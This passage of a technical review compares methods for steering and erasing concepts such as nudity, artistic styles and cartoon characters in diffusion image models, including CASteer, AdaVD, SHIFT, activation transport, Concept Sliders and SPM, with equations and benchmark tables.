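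| Proportional, $\beta = 2$ | 48.5 | 89.6 |

The stronger fixed subtraction damaged Mickey more than the proportional rule did and still left most of Snoopy. Both used the same direction, so the difference comes from the amount subtracted. This is evidence against additivity, which would require the same amount for every image and patch.

Exact projection ($\beta = 1$) didn't remove all nudity either. On SDXL, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from I2P prompts fell from 282 to 89 with $\beta = 1$, and to 26 with $\beta = 2$. Perhaps part of the concept lies outside $s$, and pushing the component along $s$ past zero compensates for what remains. Or perhaps images without nudity have a negative average component along $s$, so setting it to zero still leaves some nudity. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

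On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer reduced the detections from 646 to 7, while SAeUron, the best earlier method in the comparison, left 18. On everyday captions, FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02 and CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09. To cover all seven I2P categories, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for each category. The share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 25.6%, with a much larger drop for sexual content (60.2% to 20.7%) than for hate (44.2% to 29.0%). Li and colleagues also found hate hard to represent with one vector.

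CASteer has a mixed record of preserving other concepts. When it removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 95% to 25% for Van Gogh and from 95% to 86% for other artists. But when it removed Snoopy, it changed Mickey much more than DoCo did. DoCo, which trains the model to forget a concept, removed Snoopy almost as well (a CLIP score of 49.1), with an FID of only 31.1 on Mickey. CASteer did better on prompts that describe a character without naming it. In a user study with such prompts for Mickey, participants judged CASteer better at removing him in 84% of comparisons with SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, and preferred SPM in 2%.

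Gaintseva and colleagues argue that cross-attention outputs are a better place to intervene than the prompt embedding. Let $G$ be the matrix that maps a small change in the embedding to the resulting change in the outputs, $\Delta h = G\,\delta e$. Editing the outputs directly can produce any small change that editing the embedding can. The reverse is true only if $G$ can produce every possible output change, which it generally can't, because one embedding has to serve all layers and patches. However, the proof concerns the best possible edit for each image, while CASteer applies precomputed vectors, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CASteer will beat a good prompt filter.

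### Removing the concept from the value vectors

Changing only the value vectors in cross-attention should alter a picture's content while leaving its layout mostly intact, because the keys and queries still determine where each token affects the image. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in its AdaVD method.

AdaVD needs only the concept's name. It takes the embedding of the name's last token ("gogh" for Van Gogh), which contains information from the whole name because CLIP's text encoder passes information forward. Each cross-attention layer's own weights turn this embedding into a value vector, $v_t$. For each token $j$ of the user's prompt except the start marker, AdaVD then removes the part of the token's value vector $v^j$ that lies along $v_t$:

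$$v_r^j = v^j - \delta_j\,\frac{v_t^\top v^j}{v_t^\top v_t}\,v_t, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{s}{1+e^{-p(\cos(v_t,\,v^j)-\epsilon)}}$$

With $\delta_j = 1$, this projects the token's value onto the space perpendicular to the concept's value. To remove several concepts, AdaVD projects out the subspace that their value vectors span.

Removing a concept from a layer's values, as AdaVD does, can give a different result from projecting the embedding itself, as SAFREE does. Suppose the concept's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and a token's is $(0, 1)$. They are perpendicular, so projecting the embedding leaves the token unchanged. If a layer turns $(x, y)$ into the value $(x+y,\ y)$, the concept's value is $(1, 0)$ and the token's is $(1, 1)$. The token's value now has a component along the concept's, which AdaVD would remove, leaving $(0, 1)$.

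The factor $\delta_j$ sets the strength of removal for each token. For example, with $s = 1$, $p = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, a token with a cosine of 0.5 to the concept gets $\delta_j \approx 0.98$ and loses nearly all of its concept component, while a token with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.02 and keeps nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues added this factor because full projection sometimes removed too much from unrelated prompts. However, it means that AdaVD could miss a concept spread thinly over many tokens, as SAFREE can. Wang and colleagues show AdaVD removing rain and fog from pictures whose prompts mention neither, but only in a few examples.

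AdaVD preserves related concepts very well. When it removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.5 to 20.3, compared with 20.8 for MACE and 23.9 for SPM. Images of Mickey changed least under AdaVD, with an FID of 5.7, compared with 33.1 for SPM and 118.0 for MACE. AdaVD therefore changed Mickey about a sixth as much as SPM did, and in the CASteer experiments, SPM changed Mickey about a quarter as much as CASteer did. This suggests that AdaVD probably disturbs related characters far less than CASteer.

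AdaVD had less of an advantage on styles. When removing Monet's style, it lowered the CLIP score from 29.0 to 26.3, while an ordinary negative prompt lowered it to 24.5. However, the negative prompt had an FID of 137 on Van Gogh's style, compared with 6.9 for AdaVD.

Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering keys and values was less effective than steering the finished outputs. Steering keys and values lowered the Snoopy score from 74.3 to 62.8, while steering the outputs lowered it to 48.7. They used difference vectors and changed the keys as well as the values, so this isn't a test of AdaVD's projection.

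### Steering a transformer that has no cross-attention

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers to steer, so *SHIFT* changes the pooled text embedding and the text tokens inside the 19 double-stream blocks.

For the pooled embedding, SHIFT uses the difference between prompts with and without the concept. For the text tokens, it computes the mean difference at each of the 512 positions after each double-stream block and scales it to length 1, which gives one vector $v_{\ell,j}$ for each block $\ell$ and position $j$. SHIFT uses 20 prompt pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity.

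A block adds an update to the text representation it receives. SHIFT edits the sum, because correcting only the update would leave whatever part of the concept earlier blocks had passed on. It subtracts $\alpha v_{\ell,j}$ from each token and then rescales the token to its original length. The strength is

$$\alpha = \gamma\;\cdot\;\frac{p}{1-p}\;\cdot\;\text{clip}\big(\cos(e_{\text{prompt}}, e_{\text{concept}}),\,0,\,0.15\big)$$

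Here $p$ is the probability that the concept is present in the block's text tokens, as estimated by a linear classifier trained on the same prompt pairs. SHIFT caps the ratio $p/(1-p)$ at 20. The last factor uses the cosine similarity between the pooled embeddings of the prompt and the concept, and turns off token steering when the cosine is negative. With $\gamma = 225$ and the cosine at its cap, the strength is about 34 for $p = 0.5$ and about 8 for $p = 0.2$.

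SHIFT varies the steering strength by prompt and block. Within a block, it subtracts the same amount from every token, regardless of how much of the concept the token carries, but it uses a different direction for each position. In a test of an earlier version that steered the attention outputs, using a separate vector for each position lowered the Snoopy score from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single averaged vector lowered it only to 22.8. The separate vectors also changed other characters somewhat more than the averaged vector did.

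SHIFT and CASteer both report the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P:

| Model | Method | Unprotected | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CASteer | 646 | 7 |
| SDXL | CASteer | 282 | 26 |
| SANA | CASteer | 91 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SHIFT | 267 | 29 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | SHIFT | 612 | 105 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SHIFT | 605 | 152 |

On FLUX.1-schnell, SHIFT did clearly better than the best method that changes the weights, which left 342 detections. On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT did only slightly better than UCE, with 152 detections against UCE's 173. Removal was less complete on FLUX.1 than on the models with cross-attention, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the method. SHIFT also leaves the 38 single-stream blocks unchanged, which may let some of the concept through.

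Stronger steering removes more of the concept. Without the prompt comparison, a higher strength cut the FLUX.1-schnell count to 52, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.59 to 30.84, compared with 31.50 at the standard setting.

On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT reduced nudity detections by 90% on the 72 I2P prompts that mention nudity and by 73% on the other 4,631, so it doesn't just react to a keyword. It also removed Snoopy from images when the prompt referred to him indirectly, though less completely than when the prompt named him.

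To suppress all seven I2P categories at once, SHIFT adds their separate fields, each with its own strength. The share of inappropriate images on FLUX.1-schnell fell from 40.6% to 14.0%, and even for hate it fell from 33.8% to 8.4%. But the directions for the seven categories are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. SHIFT may therefore be removing a general quality of disturbing pictures more than seven distinct concepts. This would also help explain why Li and colleagues' two vectors lowered the rates for categories they weren't trained on.

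Small details were much harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of pictures (down from 93%), hats in 48% (down from 90%) and smiles in 47% (down from 72%). At that strength, the rest of the picture had also changed considerably. Smiles were among the easiest attributes to edit in the h-space of face models, so how easily a direction controls an attribute seems to depend on the model and layer as well as the attribute.

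When removing a style, SHIFT acts only if the cosine similarity reaches 0.2, because many unrelated prompts are slightly similar to an artist's name. With this threshold on FLUX.1-schnell, GPT-4o's recognition of Van Gogh fell from 80% to 20%, while recognition of other famous artists fell only from 85% to 81%. Recognition of the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan fell from 88% to 30%, and recognition of other modern artists fell from 86% to 75%. The same vectors can also add a concept or replace one with another, such as old with young, but the only evidence for this is example pictures.

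### Fitting a map instead of a shift

A fixed shift moves the average of a set of activations without changing their spread. Suppose one activation takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on prompts with a concept, and 0, 1 and 2 on prompts without it. The means are 4 and 1, so the shift is −3, which gives −1, 1 and 3. The average now matches that of the concept-free prompts, but −1 and 3 fall outside their range of 0 to 2, and later layers may handle these values badly.

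Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, replace the shift with a map, $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$, for each activation. They sort the values in both groups, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and choose $\omega$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(b^{(i)} - \omega a^{(i)} - \beta\right)^2$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are the sorted values. In the example, $\omega = 0.5$ and $\beta = -1$, which turns 2, 4 and 6 into exactly 0, 1 and 2. This is a simple form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The user sets a strength $\lambda$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map):

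$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

The method fits the maps in layer order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place, because a change in one layer alters the next layer's input. When removing a concept, it leaves unchanged any activation outside the range observed during fitting.

Tests of activation transport on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell used 2,048 prompts to fit the maps. On SDXL, the share of pictures in which CLIP detected a requested style rose from about 12% to 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Activation transport worked best at full strength on both models, while ITI-C, which shifts activations along the direction a linear classifier uses to separate the two groups, needed a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.1.

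The removal test used prompts that explicitly exclude an object. Image models often draw a pink elephant even when the prompt excludes it. Activation transport suppressed pink elephants, white bears and gorillas better than ITI-C, which removed them only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the picture. This task is easier than blocking unsafe content, because the prompt also excludes the object.

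It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the scaling factor $\omega$. In tests on the language model Gemma 2, activation transport reduced toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.56%, but a version that only shifted the mean reduced them to 0.54%. The layer-by-layer fitting, which both versions used, may matter more than $\omega$.

LinEAS, a later method from the same group, fits all the maps together. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that fitting each layer separately ignores how each map affects later layers. They train the maps to lower the sum, over all layers, of the squared differences between sorted activations. An optional penalty keeps most activations unchanged. LinEAS needs only 32 example prompts on each side.

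The LinEAS image experiments tested adding styles. With a one-step model, LinEAS scored 0.30 for similarity to the requested style, compared with 0.29 for activation transport. The difference was larger when ten participants chose the picture that best combined the prompt and the style while staying close to the original. They picked LinEAS 63% of the time and the runner-up 24%. Whether joint training also helps remove concepts from images remains untested.

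Neither method checks whether a prompt needs steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier to each LinEAS map to set its strength. When trained only on the original loss, the classifiers learned strengths close to 1 for every input, which amounts to ordinary LinEAS. The method therefore adds a second loss that penalises changes to the original activations.

These maps can move two images in different directions, so their success isn't evidence that a concept is one fixed vector. Each image still follows a straight path as $\lambda$ grows. But Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that intermediate levels of several attributes in FLUX.1 lie off the straight line between the extremes.

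### What each method needs, and what it can reuse

| Method | Examples per concept | Vectors or maps per concept | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | 50 or 210 prompt pairs | One vector per cross-attention layer, or per layer and step | The patch's component along the vector |
| AdaVD | The concept's name | One value vector per cross-attention layer | The token's cosine with the concept |
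| SHIFT | 20 or 135 prompt pairs | One pooled vector, and 512 token vectors for each of 19 blocks | The prompt's similarity to the concept, and a classifier in each block |
| Activation transport | 2,048 prompts in the image tests | Two numbers per steered activation | The user, from 0 to 1 |
| LinEAS | 32 prompts on each side | Two numbers per steered activation | The user, from 0 to 1 |

These methods need little storage. SHIFT's token field has about 30 million numbers and takes up 57 MB, and its classifiers take up another 182 MB. CASteer can avoid extra storage if it uses one vector per layer and no clipping, because its rule is then a matrix multiplication. On SDXL and SANA, it can replace the layer's final weights $W$ with $(I-\beta ss^\top)W$, which changes the model permanently and adds no generation time.

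None of these methods relies on one vector for all layers. With CASteer, steering any single layer of SDXL had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style just as well as steering every layer and changed other artists' pictures less, but it left more of Snoopy (a score of 57.2, against 48.7 for all layers). Late layers may be enough for texture and colour, while an object's shape also depends on earlier ones. When SHIFT was applied to FLUX.1, the early blocks contributed most to removing Snoopy, but no group of blocks worked as well as all 19 together.

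Reusing a vector across sampling steps works much better. AdaVD's value vectors are the same at every step because Stable Diffusion's text embedding and layer weights don't change during sampling. CASteer takes its SDXL vectors from a single step of SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, and applies them to all 30 steps of SDXL. SHIFT computes its field at the first step, and this removed Snoopy just as effectively as computing a separate field for each step. Both scored 18.7, compared with 28.0 without steering.

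SHIFT can succeed with one field because late steering has little effect, even though the concept's direction changes during sampling. In the worst case, the cosine between the directions at the first and second steps was only 0.26, and later directions also drift away from the first. On the four-step FLUX.1-schnell, steering the tokens in the first two steps gave a Snoopy score of 18.8. Steering them in the last two gave 26.5, the same as changing the pooled embedding alone. *DifFRACT* suggests a reason, finding that the text tokens' share of the influence on the model's output falls from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last.

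Steering also seems not to depend much on the exact direction. SHIFT computed nudity directions separately for FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev, and their average cosine similarity was 0.71, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. On FLUX.1-dev, steering with the schnell directions left 156 nudity detections, compared with 152 for the model's own directions.

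## What kind of direction is a LoRA slider?

CASteer can fold its steering rule into a layer's weights, making the edit part of the model. A LoRA slider also changes the weights, but its direction is learned through training, and users choose how far to move along it each time they generate an image.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

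$$W = W_0 + \lambda BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is small. In a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, full training would adjust about 1.64 million numbers, while a rank-one adapter has 2,560. Training fits $A$ and $B$. Users can then change the scale $\lambda$, which moves the model's weights along a straight line. A scale of zero restores the original model, and a negative scale subtracts the learned change.

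### From a ratio of probabilities to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues start with the images that the adapted model should produce. For a target concept $c_t$ ("person"), an attribute to strengthen $c_+$ ("old person") and its opposite $c_-$ ("young person"), they want

$$P^*(X\mid c_t) \propto P(X\mid c_t)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Images that look more old than young become more likely, and $\eta$ sets how much more. If the ratio is 4 for one image and 1 for another, the probability of the first relative to the second rises by a factor of 4 at $\eta = 1$ and 16 at $\eta = 2$.

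A diffusion model doesn't output $P(c_+\mid X)$, but Bayes' rule gives $P(c_+\mid X) = P(X\mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$. In the ratio, $P(X)$ cancels, and $P(c_+)/P(c_-)$ is the same for every image. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image leaves

$$\nabla\log P^*(X\mid c_t) = \nabla\log P(X\mid c_t) + \eta\,\big(\nabla\log P(X\mid c_+) - \nabla\log P(X\mid c_-)\big)$$

For a noisy image, each gradient equals the predicted noise times a factor that depends only on the noise level. That factor is the same in every term, so it cancels too:

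$$\epsilon^*(x_t, c_t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-)\big]$$

The frozen model computes the right-hand side. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the adapted model makes the same prediction from the prompt "person" alone. The finished images follow the first equation only approximately, because the formula reweights each noise level separately. Reweighting the clean images and then adding noise would generally give a different distribution.

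The term in brackets resembles the difference in classifier-free guidance. A slider replaces this term with one fixed change to the weights, much as Li and colleagues replaced it with one fixed bottleneck vector.

The difference between "old" and "young" can include more than age. If the model draws old people of one race more often than young people of that race, the slider will learn race as well. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a set of preservation concepts $\mathcal P$, such as the names of races, to both prompts:

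$$\epsilon^*(x_t, c_t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_t) + \eta\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,(c_+,p)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,(c_-,p))\big]$$

Each term now compares old and young people of the same race, so most of the effect of race cancels out. The user has to know which attributes to list, so the method doesn't prevent side effects that nobody thought of.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

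Some changes are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. For these, Gandikota and colleagues train on pairs of images, $x^A$ before the change and $x^B$ after it:

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta_-}(x_t^A,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2 + \big\|\epsilon_{\theta_+}(x_t^B,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta_-$ is the model with the slider at a negative scale, and $\theta_+$ is the model with it at a positive scale. The differences between the two pictures drive the training, because what they share favors neither sign. This loss trains both signs, whereas the text formula sets a target only for the positive one.

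An eye-size slider trained this way increased the average eye area 2.75 times, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Textual Inversion and Custom Diffusion, which learn a concept from example images without contrasting pairs, changed the eyes less and the rest of the picture more (LPIPS of 0.21 and 0.23). They also picked up hair and eye colours from the training faces. Gandikota and colleagues made more pairs with StyleGAN, an older face generator, by adjusting single neurons that control features such as the distance between the eyes.

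### What is linear about a slider?

When the rank is one, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by

$$\lambda\, b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The change always lies along $b$, but its size and sign depend on the input. With $b = (0,1)$, $a = (2,-1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the input $(3,1)$ moves the output by $(0,5)$, while the input $(1,4)$ moves it by $(0,-2)$, so the same positive setting pushes the two activations in opposite directions. In the terms used earlier, a rank-one adapter has directional linearity built into each layer, but not additivity. A working slider therefore shows that a fixed line per layer is enough for the edit, but it doesn't show that the model stores the concept as a line.

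CASteer's edited weights, $W - \beta s\,(W^\top s)^\top$, are a special case in which the original weights $W$ and the concept direction $s$ determine both vectors. A slider can learn $a$ and $b$ separately.

Even if each layer's output is linear in the scale, the output of several layers in sequence isn't. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by $1+0.5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the scale. An input of 1 becomes $(1+0.5\lambda)^2$, which is 2.25 at a scale of 1 and 0.25 at a scale of −1, so the rise is larger than the fall. At −2 the output is 0, and at −3 it returns to 0.25. A real denoiser has many more layers, nonlinear functions between them and repeated sampling steps.

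In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) observed such effects in finished images. Equal steps in the scale produced unequal visible changes, with long stretches of little change and sudden jumps. Concepts also reached their limits at different scales, so the usual test range of −3 to 3 could miss much of a slider's effect. The FreeSliders method uses sample images to estimate the scale at which each concept stops getting stronger, then spaces the settings so that each step looks about equally large. This raised the overall score of Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11 without retraining them. The score combines the range of the edit, its smoothness and how much of the original picture it preserves.

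### How well the sliders work

Gandikota and colleagues tested an age slider on 2,500 images from SDXL. They compared it with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing its prompt and reusing the original cross-attention, and with a method that combines the predictions for two prompts during sampling.

| Method | CLIP change (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Race or gender changed |
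|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without preservation terms | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combined prompts | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The slider made the strongest age edit and changed the rest of the picture least. It is this precise partly because it stays off during the early sampling steps, when the layout takes shape. Turning it on sooner strengthens the edit but changes more of the picture. The advantage varies by concept. For a sky edit, the slider's LPIPS was 0.13, close to Prompt-to-Prompt's 0.15, although its CLIP change was larger (1.56 against 0.43).

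Training without the low-rank limit gave a weaker edit and nearly four times the LPIPS. The limit leaves the adapter less room to learn accidental features of the training examples, which probably explains much of the difference. The comparison covers only age, so it can't show that concepts in general occupy only a few dimensions.

Sliders can also be combined by adding their weight changes. Gandikota and colleagues combine more than 50, though they show this only in example pictures. Within one layer, the sliders' contributions add exactly for a given input, but each slider also changes the inputs to later layers, so the visible effects can interact.

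A slider can also correct faults. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of ordinary SDXL images and in 22% of images made with a "fix hands" slider. In about 80% of pairs, most raters judged the image made with a general "repair" slider more realistic. Yet moving that slider in the opposite direction, towards distortion, improved FID, so a better FID after an edit doesn't always mean better pictures.

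Concept Sliders did less well in a later comparison. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divided the change in the intended facial attribute by the average change in other attributes, so a score below 1 means the other attributes changed more on average than the intended one. For smiles, Concept Sliders scored 0.95, against 3.20 for Asyrp and 4.47 for CASL's own method, which also edits h-space. For big noses, sliders scored 1.04, slightly better than Asyrp. The h-space methods ran on models trained on faces, whereas Concept Sliders were designed for general text-to-image models, so the models may account for part of the difference.

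### Directions without names, and sliders without training

Concept Sliders need someone to name each attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find the attributes automatically:

1. Generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, with different random seeds.
2. Compute the predicted clean image at each sampling step and turn it into a CLIP vector.
3. Run principal component analysis on these vectors.
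4. For each direction $v_i$, train a rank-one adapter to minimise $1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$, where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the adapter causes in the image's CLIP vector.

Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one graphics card. The directions are perpendicular in CLIP's space, but the adapters need not be perpendicular in weight space.

SliderSpace tested coverage by comparing generated artworks with images made from the names of 4,388 artists. Ten automatic directions matched the FID of 64 hand-made Concept Sliders, and results improved up to about 40 directions. With a fixed training budget, rank-one adapters did better than higher-rank ones. Directions trained on "person" also worked on "police", "athlete" and even "dog". The method also works on FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion transformer, so sliders don't depend on a U-Net bottleneck.

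FreeSliders still requires the concept to be named in prompts, but it needs no training. It runs the first sampling steps with the base prompt alone, then evaluates the slider formula during the remaining steps, with one pass through the network for each of the three prompts. Generating an image takes 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but this avoids the 22 minutes needed to train an adapter for each concept. On ten concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, FreeSliders had a slightly wider range than Concept Sliders (2.85 against 2.54) and a much lower LPIPS (0.018 against 0.062).

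For every image and step, FreeSliders recomputes the difference that a Concept Slider learns to imitate. Its lower LPIPS suggests that compressing this changing difference into one weight direction loses some precision. Differences in scale and in when each edit begins could also contribute to the lower LPIPS.

### What a negative scale does

A slider at a negative scale doesn't delete anything. The original weights still hold whatever the model needs to draw the concept, and the adapter only works against them. Nor does the slider generally project the concept out. For a rank-one adapter with $b$ of length 1, the layer's output along $b$ is

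$$b\cdot W_0x + \lambda\,(a\cdot x)$$

This is zero for every input only if $\lambda a = -W_0^\top b$. CASteer uses this value, but slider training doesn't require it, so a reversed slider may remove too little from one image and too much from another.

Reversing a LoRA slider also moves an image towards the concept's opposite, rather than towards its absence. Reversing an age slider makes people younger, which is useful because the model can draw youth, but Snoopy has no opposite for it to draw. Gandikota and colleagues measured 15 sliders at 12 scales and found roughly symmetric effects for pairs such as "expensive" and "cheap". Sliders with no natural opposite, such as glasses, had a limited range on the negative side. Some of that limit is unavoidable because a face without glasses can't lose them, so the test provides little evidence about pictures that do contain glasses.

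People don't always use a slider in both directions. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor that follows written instructions, used Concept Sliders to make 195,525 training examples. For age, it used only the direction that makes people older.

Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, go further and train separate adapters for turning a lamp on and off. To train the "on" adapter, they run the model at two opposite scales and take half the difference in predicted velocity per unit of scale:

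$$\Delta = \frac{v(+\lambda)-v(-\lambda)}{2\lambda}$$

The difference cancels the base model's prediction and every part of the adapter's effect that is the same for both signs. In the two-layer example, it gives $(2.25-0.25)/2 = 1$, and the squared term disappears. So a clean $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee that the negative scale has the exact opposite effect of the positive one. Training on about 320 image pairs also encourages $\Delta$ to point in opposite directions for the "on" and "off" tasks.

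Even so, Golenderov and colleagues use the negative scale only during training. A bright lamp can wash out shadows and surface colours, so turning it off means restoring details that the picture no longer contains. They don't report scores for the reversed "on" adapter, so this difficulty is inferred from the task rather than measured. Removing nudity poses a similar problem, because the model has to draw clothes that weren't there.

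### Rank-one adapters trained to erase

Instead of reversing an adapter that strengthens a concept, it is possible to train one to remove it. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, do this with a rank-one adapter called SPM, which Lyu and colleagues presented at the CVPR 2024 computer vision conference. Each adapted layer computes

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

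so $v_{\text{sig}}$ sets the direction of the change and $v_{\text{reg}}$ sets its amount. The adapter learns to replace the prediction for the unwanted concept $c_{\text{tar}}$ with

$$\epsilon(x_t,c_{\text{sur}}) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,c_{\text{tar}})-\epsilon(x_t,c_{\text{sur}})\big]$$

where $c_{\text{sur}}$ is a substitute, usually a blank prompt. If one predicted value is 0.8 with the concept and 0.5 with the blank prompt, the target at $\eta=1$ is 0.2. Training therefore aims past the blank prompt's prediction, and it does so at the setting that users will apply.

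Two additions protect other concepts. During training, a second loss keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original model's for randomly chosen prompt embeddings, mostly ones unlike the target concept. During generation, a gate multiplies the adapter's effect by the prompt's similarity to the target concept. This similarity is either the CLIP similarity or the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger.

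Lyu and colleagues compared SPM with three methods that retrain the model's own weights. These are the results for removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score (lower is better) | Mickey, FID from original images | Pikachu, FID from original images | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 74.4 | – | – | 13.24 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 13.24 |
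| ESD | 44.5 | 129.1 | 72.2 | 13.68 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 | 110.9 | 71.2 | 15.42 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 16.84 |

SPM preserved other characters best, but ESD removed more of Snoopy. CLIP matched about 80% of SPM's images to "Snoopy" rather than to the substitute, compared with 22% for ESD. Lyu and colleagues argue from example pictures that SPM does remove the character, and that scores lower than SPM's mostly reflect changes to the background.

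Raising SPM's rank from 1 to 2, 4 or 8 made no consistent difference to the removal of Mickey. One dimension per layer was enough for this objective, although an adapter in every layer still gives the model many directions in total. Without the extra training loss and the gate, the adapter lowered Mickey's score from 71.9 to 45.7 but gave Snoopy an FID of 103.5. With both, Mickey's score was 63.0 and Snoopy's FID was 31.3. Much of SPM's precision therefore comes from the extra loss and the gate, which together also weaken the removal.

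With SPM, NudeNet detected 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. This took five times as much training as usual, a larger $\eta$ and a doubled gate. The adapters transfer to community versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining, but in one example on such a model, the nudity adapter didn't clothe people until Lyu and colleagues doubled its strength. They concluded that the method didn't yet meet their expectations for a safe service.

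In the later AdaVD and CASteer tests, SPM changed other characters fairly little but removed the target less completely than newer methods did, including when a prompt described the character without naming it. The gate may explain the weakness on these indirect prompts, because they contain none of the name's tokens and may have a low CLIP similarity to the name.

More recent low-rank erasers add a way to control the adapter. *UnGuide* (2025) combines a LoRA with a guidance mechanism, *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses gated adapters, and *UnHype* (2026) uses a second network to generate the LoRA weights.

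### Does reversing a learned concept remove it?

The closest tests use task vectors, which are full-rank relatives of sliders. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, train a model to produce the unwanted concept, take the change in its weights, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

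Because the subtraction doesn't refer to any prompt, Pham and colleagues expected it to work better on prompts they hadn't anticipated. They confirmed this on a small model of handwritten digits. When they trained the model to avoid the digit 0 for one prompt, other prompts still produced it. Subtracting the weight change made a 0 less likely even with the prompt they found most effective at producing one. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult, since subtracting too much damages the rest of the model.

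In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles. They used a classifier to check whether each image showed the concept. STEREO, in the last column, is an erasure method designed to resist adversarial prompts.

| Test | Reversed task vector | ESD-U | UCE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
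| Erased concept, ordinary prompts (lower is better) | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Erased concept, Textual Inversion (lower is better) | 6.2% | 31.8% | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Erased concept, UnlearnDiffAtk (lower is better) | 10.3% | 16.6% | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 60.4% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 52.8% |

Reversal removed the concept from nearly all ordinary images and resisted adversarial inputs much better than UCE, but it also made the model worse at drawing unrelated things. The removal was also incomplete. When Lu and colleagues hid part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and had the model fill in the missing part, the result was still recognisable.

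They also varied the strength of each edit. With task vectors, the distance between the edited and original images in CLIP's space grew roughly in proportion to the strength, whereas with ESD it levelled off. At least by this measure, moving the weights in a straight line can change the images fairly steadily.

These results show that reversing a weight change can remove a concept, but a slider differs from a task vector in ways that could affect removal. A task vector comes from training on the concept itself and can alter every weight in the U-Net, whereas a Concept Slider has low rank and learns a contrast between two prompts, with preservation terms that narrow its effect. This narrower effect should reduce the damage to unrelated concepts, but it could also leave more of the unwanted concept behind, as Li and colleagues' reversed "sexual" vector did. To test this directly, researchers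 could train one low-rank adapter to strengthen a concept and another to erase it, then reverse the first and compare the two at equal image quality.

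## Is a visual concept a line, a subspace or a curve?

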